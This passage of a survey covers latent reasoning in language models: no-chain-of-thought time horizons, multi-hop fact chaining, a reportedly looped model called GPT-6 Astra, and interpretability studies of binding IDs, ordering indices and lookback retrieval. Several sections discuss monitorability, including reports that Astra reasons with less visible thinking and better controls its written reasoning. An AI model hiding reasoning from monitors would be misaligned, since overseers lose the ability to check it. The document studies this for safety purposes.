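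These results bear on a prediction that the researcher Leo Gao made in January 2023. He suggested that future models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Gao turned the prediction into two questions on Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts. The easier one was whether a model could add uranium's atomic number to Leonhard Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder one was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time.

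Greenblatt concluded that the prediction was wrong. On similar questions with other facts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89% when it had to add two facts and 36% when it had to use the sum to find a third. So by the end of 2025 the prediction had clearly failed for the first type of question, but only partly for the second.

### Measuring hidden reasoning in minutes

Hops are a convenient unit for chains of facts but not for mathematics or programming. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and their co-authors used human working time instead. They ran 14 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks while preventing them from writing any reasoning before the answer. For each model, they fitted a curve to the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

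P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a ln t + b))

The time horizon is the t at which P is one half, or e^(−b/a). For GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes, and across the models it doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. When models are allowed to reason in writing, the horizon on software tasks has doubled about every 182 days. The two trends were similar until GPT-4 and then diverged, because most later progress came from written reasoning.

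As a check, Ward and colleagues also measured a task's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve it in eight attempts. GPT-5.5 could solve tasks without writing out its reasoning that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. This horizon doubled every 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571 days.

The three-minute figure is very imprecise. GPT-5.5's confidence interval runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Only some of the benchmarks have measured human times, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of the others. Using only measured times hardly changes the doubling time, which becomes 349 days, but the upper end of its interval then exceeds five years. Only one of the short-answer benchmarks behind the main result had typical human times above half an hour, and some models did better on it than on tasks that take people five minutes. The fitted success curve cannot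 represent that pattern because it declines steadily as tasks get longer.

Memorisation can also raise the score, since some benchmarks test factual recall. But Ward and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound on hidden reasoning, because an instruction to answer immediately is unusual for a model trained to reason in writing, and other prompts might elicit more hidden reasoning. The broad upward trend remained when they dropped any single model or added longer tasks. Their central forecast was a horizon of seven minutes by 2028 and about 25 minutes by 2030.

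### GPT-6 Astra

The forecast was out of date as soon as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that, without written reasoning, Astra can do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models could. The card also reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated Astra's horizon without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That increase is just over three doublings, which would have taken more than three years on the earlier trend. AISI cautioned that its estimate for Astra might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

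In December, AISI published further results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Astra could now solve problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the best previously tested model could solve problems that take them about six minutes. Both figures are higher than September's, but Astra's is still more than six times the other model's.

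A broader test gave a similar number with much less certainty. Members of Ward's team ran Astra on 37 of their benchmarks for *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the suite no longer had enough hard tasks to show where the model fails. A curve fitted to the real short-answer results put the horizon at two and a half hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of two to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval of eight minutes to one hour. With one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, the central estimate was over an hour.

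Critics correctly objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on such tasks, and that the upper end of the interval comes mostly from this assumption. The lower end is better supported, because the estimate was still 9.2 minutes when all the saturated benchmarks were left out, which probably makes it too low. GPT-5.5's estimate was three minutes with those easy benchmarks included.

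The individual scores are more informative than the combined horizon.

| Benchmark, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 64% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

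Astra gained most on several tasks that require one step after another, and it followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error. But it barely improved on Sudoku, which also requires many dependent steps, so whatever changed in Astra did not help equally with all long computations. Adding 500 filler tokens still raised its score in competition mathematics by another 12 points.

In September 2026, Subramani compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on chains of facts. Subramani wrote 24 new prompts because of a suspicion that Astra's mathematics results came from having seen the problems in training. Each model answered 22 of the prompts 20 times each and the other two 50 times each, for a total of 540 answers per model. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts.

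Four of the prompts form a series involving a capital city's airport that is named after an inventor. The answer to each is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The prompts differ in how far back the chain starts. The step counts below treat the airport and its inventor as one step.

| Where the question starts | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
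|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube, whose farthest-downstream capital is Belgrade | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, whose longest river is the Danube | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The city where Albert Einstein was born | 6 | 20% | 0% |

From all the prompts, Subramani estimates that when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, Astra can handle roughly four or five hops and Sol two or three. The estimate is rough because each percentage measures how reliably a model answers one particular question, and 50 answers to the same question contain much less information than answers to 50 questions. The difference between 70% and 62% could be chance. A question's difficulty also depends on more than the number of hops. Sol failed every time on a fairly short question that involved matching the first three letters of a name, while Astra answered a longer version correctly every time. Still,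 the gap between the two models is too large and too consistent for these weaknesses to explain.

### Looping or general ability

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked Astra's improved performance to a new technique that would also make less of the model's thinking visible. The technique, recurrent depth, runs some of a model's layers more than once for each token, feeding the output of a later layer back into an earlier one. Models that use it are also called looped transformers.

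Looping could solve the problem of a bridge entity appearing too late. Suppose again that "Texas" is ready only at layer 18, after the layers that could turn it into "Austin" (8 to 15). A 32-layer model that runs layers 5 to 20 twice can look up the capital on the second pass. Back-patching does this by hand, but a looped model learns during training what to send back.

Subramani gives two reasons why this might help with long chains in particular. Each pass gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. Each pass also sends back a whole vector, whereas a written chain of thought sends back only one token at a time.

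Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the report by saying that the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*). That bound limits how many operations Astra can perform in sequence before it produces a token, but it doesn't settle whether looping caused the improvement. The 32-layer model in the example runs 48 layers, only one and a half times as many, and that is enough to make the second lookup possible. An ordinary 48-layer model would have the same depth but would need to store the second fact again in its upper layers.

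OpenAI also says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain why Astra can better control what it writes in its chain of thought. This statement applies only to control over written reasoning, not to the ability to do without it. The card adds that the two abilities rose together and that control increased especially during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers. If both abilities have the same cause, that would point to training, but the correlation is weak evidence that they do.

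According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the gains in hidden reasoning to Astra being more intelligent overall. Subramani objects that this hardly explains them, because something specific in the model must allow more retrievals and more operations on what it retrieves. Greenblatt's results somewhat support the objection. Claude Opus 4.5 is newer and generally stronger than Opus 4 but did worse on chains of natural facts, so greater general ability does not automatically bring more hidden hops. However, scores on two-hop questions rose from 9.7% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro well before Astra, and there is no public evidence that looping contributed to that rise.

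Only OpenAI can test this directly, either by retraining Astra without the loop or by changing the number of passes in the existing model and seeing which chains fail. Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki has promised more details of the architecture. He also expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor even without changes in architecture.

### Size, training and architecture

None of the comparisons between frontier models isolates the effect of size, because developers mostly keep parameter counts secret and successive models also differ in training data and methods. The rise from GPT-4 to Astra therefore doesn't show how hidden reasoning changes with model size.

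Among models with public parameter counts, size appears to help only modestly. The larger LLaMA-2 models were better at recalling the bridge entity but not at using it. Before Yu and colleagues modified the models they studied, Llama 3 8B scored only five percentage points higher than Llama 3.2 3B on two-hop questions. Meta trained those two models differently, so size may not explain the whole gap.

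Training matters even when model size is fixed. Yang, Kassner and colleagues saw latent two-hop reasoning emerge during a single model's pretraining, and Balesni and colleagues found that whether the same model can combine two facts depends on how it learned them.

The best evidence on architecture comes from small models. When Yu and colleagues added a second-pass component to Llama 3.2 3B, the model scored more than three times as high as the unmodified 8B model. Part of that gain may have come from training on the task, but a 3-billion-parameter model evidently stores many facts that it cannot combine in a single pass. Its low score without the component is therefore weak evidence of how many hops a model of that size could learn to take.

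## How a model marks which attribute belongs to which entity

A model can answer a question about Dallas from facts in its weights, but many other questions depend on facts stated only in the current text. Suppose a text describes a green square and a blue circle, and the model has to name the circle's colour. The model must represent which colour (the attribute) goes with which shape (the entity), because the words "green", "square", "blue" and "circle" would also appear in a description of a blue square and a green circle. This is the binding problem, which psychologists also study in human perception.

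A model cannot have learned in training a pairing that appears only in its prompt, so the pairing has to be in its activations. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) examined how models from the Pythia and original LLaMA families represent such pairings. In the main task, the model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then has to name Bob's city. To answer "Bangkok", it must connect Bob with Thailand and recall Thailand's capital.

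### Content plus a binding vector

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair an abstract label, a binding ID, and records it at both members of the pair. The label is the same whichever names and countries the text uses. For entity e and attribute a in pair k, counting from zero, the activations are roughly:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms represent the content, such as "Bob" or "Thailand", and the b terms are binding vectors. The vectors b_E(1) at "Bob" and b_A(1) at "Thailand" can differ, as long as the model treats them as a match. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose binding vector matches his. Feng and Steinhardt suspect that attention heads make this comparison, but they did not identify which ones.

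If the account is right, the activations should be factorizable, so the activation at "France" should contain the country and its label but nothing about Alice in particular. The researchers tested this on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA by transplanting activations between texts. When they replaced the activation at the first country with its counterpart from another text, the model answered as if Alice lived in the new country's capital, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. If the other text paired Carol with Japan, for example, and the activation at "Japan" contained Carol's name, the model should not have treated Japan as Alice's country. When the researchers replaced the activations at both the first person and the first country, the model gave the new city when asked about the new person, and a nearly even spread over the possible answers when asked about Alice.

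The account also predicts that the model should find a partner by its label rather than by its position in the text. LLaMA and Pythia apply position information inside each attention layer instead of adding it to the residual stream, so the researchers could change a token's apparent position without changing its activation. They gradually swapped the two people's positions, and the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, because the model is slightly biased toward whichever country comes later, regardless of which person the question asks about. The study's accuracy figures correct for this bias.

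### Exchanging the vectors

A more direct test is to change the labels and leave the content as it is. The binding vectors themselves are unknown, but their differences are easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average at the first country. The individual countries cancel out, which leaves

Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

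Adding this vector to the activation at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the two labels, so that the model answers "Bangkok" for Alice and "Paris" for Bob. The researchers did the same for the people, with a vector estimated from the names. As a control, they used random vectors of the same length.

| Vectors exchanged | Original answer for first person | Original answer for second person | Same, with random vectors |
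|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | – |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% | 98% and 100% |
| People only | 0% | 1% | 98% and 100% |
| Countries and people | 97% | 99% | 97% and 100% |

With two possible answers, a model that had lost track of the pairing would be right about half the time. Accuracy near zero means the model consistently chose the wrong partner. In the last row, two exchanges disturb the activations more than one does, yet they restore the original answers because the labels match again.

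The altered pairing also affects reasoning that depends on it. A harder version of the question includes statements such as "the person living in Paris likes tan" and "the person living in Edinburgh likes rust", then asks for someone's favourite colour. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 73 to 79% of these questions correctly. Exchanging one set of vectors cut this to between 24 and 28%, and exchanging both brought it back to between 71 and 77%.

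Binding vectors estimated from other kinds of text also work for people and countries. When Feng and Steinhardt removed the binding information from texts with three people, accuracy was near the chance level of 33%. Adding vectors from texts about favourite foods raised it to 80%, and vectors from texts about coloured shapes raised it to 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own vectors. Blends of binding vectors usually worked too, if they were far enough apart. When two vectors were nearly the same, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA confused which attribute belonged to which entity.

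### An index of order

In all these texts, the first person goes with the first country, so the label could mean either "these two belong together" or just "first". In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue that it mostly means "first". They use the term "ordering ID" for the part of the activation that records an item's place in the order.

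They gave LLaMA 2 7B texts that listed seven items in seven boxes, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ended with a phrase like "Box Z contains the". From 1,000 such texts, they collected the activations at the box's name in the final phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, most clearly layer 8, the boxes were arranged along one direction in the order they were listed, regardless of their names.

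To check whether the model uses this direction, they edited the activation x at the name of the first box. With P for the projection onto the leading directions, v for the size of a step and α for the strength of the edit:

x* = x + αPᵀ(Px + βv)

The number of steps, β, runs from 0 to 6. If the direction encodes order, one step should produce the second item in the list, two steps the third, and so on. Two of the paper's examples show how closely the results matched this prediction.

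| Steps | Item expected in list 1 | Model's answer | Item expected in list 2 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone | boot | boot |
| 2 | map | map | fan | fan |
| 3 | coat | map | crown | crown |
| 4 | string | string | guitar | guitar |
| 5 | watch | watch | bag | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat | watch | watch |

Both misses are off by one place. Dai and colleagues attribute them to the index being continuous, with each place in the list covering a range along the direction, so that a step of fixed size can stop short of the next range or jump over it. Averaged over six sets of texts with different verbs, each item's score peaked at about the number of steps that matched its place. The same kind of edit also worked in Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

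The index appears to track the order of the boxes rather than their token positions, although later boxes also come further into the text. Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, which moves every box without changing the order. The value along the direction still followed the order closely and had almost no correlation with filler length. They also inserted a long run of "ah, ah" after the first pair. The edits had much the same effect as before, whereas a step that moved the model's lookup by a fixed number of tokens would have landed among the interjections.

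Another control used texts rewritten so that the items and boxes were no longer related, for example by mentioning an apple and, elsewhere, Box E. The index values of the first item and the first box still corresponded almost as well as in the original texts. So the model seems to number things in the order they appear, whether or not the text connects them.

In Feng and Steinhardt's original account, the label marks a pair. Dai and colleagues instead describe the model as numbering the entities and the attributes, and matching those that have the same number. The exchange experiment fits both accounts. Feng and Steinhardt estimated their vectors by subtracting an average over first-mentioned items from an average over second-mentioned ones, so the vectors would include any difference in order. Even in their texts that name both people before both countries, the people and their countries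 appear in the same order. Position independence holds under either account, because the researchers changed the apparent positions of activations that already contained the index.

A single shared number is not enough when the order of the entities differs from the order of the attributes, as when one box holds several items. In a 2025 conference version of the work, Dai and colleagues tested lists in which one box held three of the seven items. Recovering the places of all three from the activation at the box took more than 20 directions, so the model does not use one simple counter in such cases. The researchers edited only the final mention of the box, and did not show how the model builds the index while reading the list or which heads use it afterwards.

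Later work supports the central role of order. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that recent binding studies commonly find models relying on ordering information that is independent of content. In its summary, this information forms at the entity's tokens in the middle layers and then moves to the last position, where the model uses it to retrieve the attribute. In longer lists, however, the ordering information is reliable mainly for the first and last entries, and models also use other mechanisms.

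### Binding without labels

Feng and Steinhardt found one task on which a model bound attributes to entities differently. They asked Tulu 13B, a model further trained to follow instructions, to classify film reviews by choosing a letter. The options came before the review, for instance "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive". They also ran a second prompt with the letters swapped and copied activations from the ends of its option lines into the run on the first prompt.

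If the model used binding IDs, this should have made no difference, because "Negative" is the first option in both prompts and its activation would contain the same word and the same binding ID. But copying only the activations for the last fragment of the option word and the space after it switched the model's answers almost completely. The copied activations must therefore contain the letter itself, or something equivalent to it. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

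An ordering index would not explain the result either, because "Negative" and "Positive" appear in the same order in both prompts. However, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes a later proposal that models answer multiple-choice questions by finding the right option's place in the list and then looking up the letter at that place. Both explanations could be correct, but for different models or prompt formats. Most multiple-choice tests put the question first, but Feng and Steinhardt deliberately put it after the options, so that the model had to bind letters to options before processing the question.

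Training can also determine which strategy a model learns. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), every model trained on text alone bound shapes and colours by a positional shortcut, while every model trained on images and text transferred the colour to the shape's position. The same circuit analysis was impractical on large models, so the study used probes. These could read colours more easily at the shape words in large vision-language models than in their text-only counterparts. This fits the same pattern but does not show that the models use that information.

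A small model without binding IDs might therefore still bind correctly by another route.

### How large a model has to be

Feng and Steinhardt report binding IDs in "every sufficiently large model" of the Pythia and LLaMA families, but do not give a parameter count for "sufficiently large". Their size comparison included LLaMA models up to 30 billion parameters and left out the 65-billion version because of the cost. They used texts with three people and shifted the binding IDs so that the first person should get the second person's country, the second person the third's, and the third person the first's. Larger models gave answers that matched the shift more often, and the researchers conclude that only the larger models had binding IDs.

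The comparison gives no sign of a different mechanism in the smallest models, and it is a weak test of whether they lack this one. A model that cannot answer the unaltered question will not give the predicted answer after the shift either, even if it has labelled every pair. The question also requires the name of a capital, so a small model can fail because it has not learned that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand. Texts that require the model only to repeat the attribute would test binding without also testing geography.

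Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used such texts in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, but they measured recall and did not intervene on the binding. Their prompts assign a one-word task to each entity and then ask for one entity's task. When the prompt contained a single pair, Pythia-70M was right 7% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing. A single pair cannot be confused with another, so this model fails at a step before binding. On a second version of the test, Pythia-160M scored 59% with one pair, while eleven other models with up to 3 billion parameters scored between 92% and 99%.

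Above that size, Pythia shows no clear behavioural threshold. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured the number of pairs at which recall fell more than halfway from its single-pair level to chance. This number was 3 for the 410-million-parameter model, reached 6 at intermediate sizes, and was 4 for the 12-billion model. In the newer Qwen2.5 family it rose from 3 at 0.5 billion parameters to 16 at 7 billion, but the 3-billion model did better than the 7-billion one, so the effect of size depends on the family. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that recall scores cannot identify the mechanism, because a model could get the same score by losing the pairing or by failing to retrieve it.

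Interventions do show an order-based mechanism in models much smaller than LLaMA. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found the mechanism in all of them, including Gemma 2 2B, which counts as small by the usual 3-billion threshold. In the Qwen family, the mechanism's effect grew with model size. In pretrained models with at least 2 billion parameters, the mechanism therefore probably strengthens with size rather than appearing suddenly. There is little evidence either way for smaller pretrained models.

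Binding does not need billions of parameters. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained a transformer with the dimensions of GPT-2 small from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". In place of these words, they used arbitrary tokens in constantly new pairings. At the final "Bob", they subtracted the average activation for the second pair and added the average for the first, with both averages taken from other entities. The network switched to the other attribute every time. Patching individual heads suggested that two heads in the first layer retrieve the label of the entity in the question, and then heads spread over several later layers retrieve the attribute. This is close to a full counterpart of the mechanism in LLaMA, although only for two pairs, and the label is again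 the pair's place in the order.

A 35-million-parameter network with no attention passed the same exchange test, though how it implements the labels is unknown. The variety of the training data mattered more than the architecture. The exchange worked 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens and nearly always with larger vocabularies.

Li and Webb also compared two sizes of transformer directly on a related task. The networks saw three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB and had to complete a new example in the same pattern. With 50 different tokens to learn from, a network of 0.53 million parameters had the abstract mechanism by the time it had learned the task: swapping its internal representation of the pattern switched its answer in 96% of cases. A network of 86 million parameters learned the task sooner, but at first it used a statistical shortcut, and the swap had no effect. It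 developed the abstract mechanism only after about 6.5 times as much training. Li and Webb think the small network lacked the capacity for the shortcut. However, both networks were trained only on this task, whereas Pythia-70M, which is similar in size to the larger one, has to predict every kind of text.

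## How bound entities are retrieved from long texts

A model can reliably look up a pairing by its position in the order of entries when a text contains only two or three, but this method becomes unreliable in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger tested the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on lists of 20 entries. Position almost entirely determined the model's answers for the first and last entries, but accounted for only about 20% of its answers in the middle. For those middle entries, the model often named an entry a few places away from the one that position indicated.

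These figures come from runs in which the researchers made positional cues conflict with other cues. In ordinary runs, the same model answered about 98% of questions correctly, so it must have other ways of finding an entry.

### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

If the second clause of a list is "Ann loves pie", a model asked what Ann loves can locate Ann in the second clause and return the food from that clause. This is positional retrieval. The model can also search for the food whose activation carries the name "Ann", which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call lexical retrieval. Lexical retrieval is possible because "pie" comes after "Ann", so attention can copy the name into the activation at "pie".

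The model cannot use lexical retrieval to answer "Who loves pie?" It processes "Ann" before it reaches "pie", so the activation at "Ann" cannot contain anything about pie. For such questions the model uses reflexive retrieval instead. The position of "pie" in the text stores a pointer to "Ann", the position of "pie" in the question retrieves that pointer, and the last position uses it to find "Ann".

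The reflexive route therefore needs an extra step, and the researchers found signs of it in Gemma 2 2B. In texts about items in boxes, when they blocked attention from the box's name in the question to its earlier mention, accuracy at naming the item in the box fell to 6%. When the model instead had to name the box that held an item, accuracy was still 90% after they blocked attention from the item in the question to every earlier item and box.

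To separate the three routes, the researchers wrote pairs of texts for which each route gives a different answer. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the counterfactual text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They ran the model on the counterfactual text, copied the activation at the last position and inserted it into the run on the original text, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer.

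| What controls the answer | Content of the copied activation | Answer from the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional retrieval | Second clause | jam |
| Lexical retrieval | The name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive retrieval | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing in the copied activation | – | tea |

The answer "pie" does not show whether the copied activation contains a pointer or the finished answer. To distinguish the two, the researchers changed the counterfactual so that Ann loves cod, which does not appear in the original text. A finished answer would make the model output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have no match in the original text. The model did not output "cod" in this test, but it did when they copied the activation one layer later, so it can output a word that is absent from the text.

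### How the mix changes along a list

As the list grew from 3 entries to 20, positional retrieval stayed strong at both ends but weakened in the middle, where the other two routes dominated. Of these two, reflexive retrieval mattered more when the answer was the first item in its clause, and lexical retrieval when it was the last. Padding the shorter lists to the length of a 20-entry list changed little, so the number of entries matters more than the number of words, at least at that length.

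Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the mix in a formula for the score of entry i. With i_P, i_L and i_R for the entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive routes indicate:

Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

N is a bell curve centred on i_P. Its width σ and the weights w_lex and w_ref vary with position in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The positional term therefore supports several neighbouring entries, while each of the other terms supports exactly one.

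The texts describe musicians, each with a genre and an instrument. A list of 20 allows 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. For each combination, the researchers averaged the model's output probabilities over 150 interventions. They fitted the formula on 70% of the combinations and tested it on some of the rest. The scores below measure how similar the predicted and actual probabilities are, and a score of 1 means the distributions are identical.

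| Formula | Question asks for the musician (first item) | Question asks for the instrument (last item) |
|---|---|---|
| All three routes | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every entry | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The 95% agreement in the study's summary is the average of this similarity score, not the share of answers the formula predicts correctly. It was measured on Gemma 2 2B in runs where the three routes conflict, though the scores for Qwen2.5-7B were nearly as high. In an ordinary text the routes agree. When the researchers made position agree with one of the other routes, the model consistently named the entry they both indicated.

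The blurring of position in the middle has a geometric explanation, which Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, derived from the activation h at the end of a question:

h = c + a_p + ε

Here c depends on the text, a_p depends only on the place p of the fact the question asks about, and ε is noise. Zhou averaged the change in h when the question switches from one fact to another, which gives the difference between two a_p vectors. Zhou then added this difference to h in texts about other people. With four facts to choose from, the model switched to the intended fact in 84% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 54% for Gemma-3-4B and 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. Adding random vectors of the same length almost never caused the intended switch.

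In lists of up to eight facts, the a_p vectors form a chain, with consecutive vectors closer together later in the list. If the model picks the fact whose vector is nearest to h − c, its chance of picking the right one is at most 1 − Q(d/2σ), where d is the distance from a_p to its closest neighbour, σ here is the standard deviation of the noise, and Q is the tail probability of a normal distribution. Vectors that are closer together are therefore easier to confuse. Within each model, d accounted for 82% of the variation in how reliably the added vector led to a given fact.

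### Failures in longer texts

Entries in a list usually have other text between them. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to 500 tokens of filler between entries, about 10,000 in total, lexical retrieval in Gemma 2 2B weakened. Positional information also became noisier and almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first entry.

This may help to explain the "lost in the middle" effect. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that models retrieve information from the middle of long texts much less accurately than from either end, and that the performance of 18 frontier models declined well before their maximum text length. The link is still a hypothesis, because the filler experiment measured which route controlled the answer but did not trace the model's own errors to a weakened route.

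Some of those errors occur even though the right pairing is in the activations. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models eight pairs, then 64 random tokens, then a question about one pair. They trained a probe to read the right answer from the activations at the end of the question and tested it on questions the model got wrong. Across 14 models with enough errors to measure, the probe recovered the right answer about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight. Its answer also changed to match when the researchers asked about a different pair in the same list, so it was not just detecting which words were present.

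They then steered the activation away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, without using the correct answer. In a similar test with six pairs, accuracy rose in all eight models they tried, by 17 percentage points on average and by 43 points in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Steering also made between 3% and 36% of the previously correct answers wrong. Still, a small model that names the wrong partner may well have represented the right one. The probe found no sign of this in Pythia-410M, the smallest model in the study, though a failed probe does not prove that the representation is absent.

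### No threshold between 2 and 72 billion parameters

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mix of three routes in all nine models they tested, which ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran every model on two tasks, and Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten. Because even the smallest models used all three routes, the results count against a size threshold within that range, but there could still be one below 2 billion parameters. Zhou found that the order-based vectors work in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which extends the range down slightly for the positional route only.

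The strength of retrieval does change with model size, as with positional retrieval in the Qwen family. In 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the number of pairs at which recall falls halfway to chance grows roughly as N^0.82, where N is the parameter count. Doubling a model's size would multiply that number by about 1.8. The models came from only four families, and the 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25. The fit also does not show which retrieval route improved.

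Training also affects the mix of retrieval mechanisms. In *Seeing to Generalize*, only the models trained purely on text relied on position, a method that tends to fail in texts longer than the training examples. Zhou followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 through pretraining. After 5 billion tokens, its activations at the end of a question depended on the person named. By 42 billion tokens, they depended on the order of the facts, at a point when the model still answered only half the questions correctly.

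### Lookbacks: pointer, address and payload

All three retrieval routes have to connect the end of a question with an earlier word. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) call the general pattern a lookback in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information, such as "first character". One copy, the address, sits at an earlier word alongside the payload, which is the information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later position. An attention head there computes a query from the pointer and a key from the address. The query matches the key, and the head copies the payload to the later position.

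In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. To answer what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model uses two lookbacks. The first uses "first character" and "first object" to find "first drink", and the second uses "first drink" to find the word "beer". Researchers located these steps in the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

| Layers | Position | Information there |
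|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Bob" and "bottle" in the story | First character; first object |
| 33–38 | "beer" | First character and first object (address), first drink (payload) |
| By 34 | End of the question | First character and first object (pointer) |
| 34–52 | End of the question | First drink (pointer for the second lookback) |
| From 56 | End of the question | The word "beer" |

The best evidence for the second lookback comes from copying activations between two runs of the model. In the original run, the question was about Carla's cup, and the answer was "coffee", the second drink in the story. The counterfactual story reversed the order of the characters and used different drinks, and its answer was "tea", the first drink. When the researchers copied the activation at the end of the question from the counterfactual run into the original run, at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered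 "beer", the first drink in the original story, which was not the answer in either run. The activation must have contained "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. Copying it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases.

If Bob cannot see what Carla does in the story, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains. Adding a sentence stating that Bob can observe Carla changes the answer to "coffee", and Prakash and colleagues traced this change to a third lookback. Replacing activations at that sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and replacing them at the question changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both were replaced, as expected if a pointer and an address have to match. The payload is probably Carla's place in the order, although the experiments with two characters could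 not settle this.

The same interventions worked in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers tested smaller models only on whether they answered correctly. For the interventions, they chose models that scored above 80% both with and without statements about who can observe whom.

| Model | Characters cannot observe each other | Story says who can observe whom |
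|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (base model) | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 81% | 68% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 95% | 92% |
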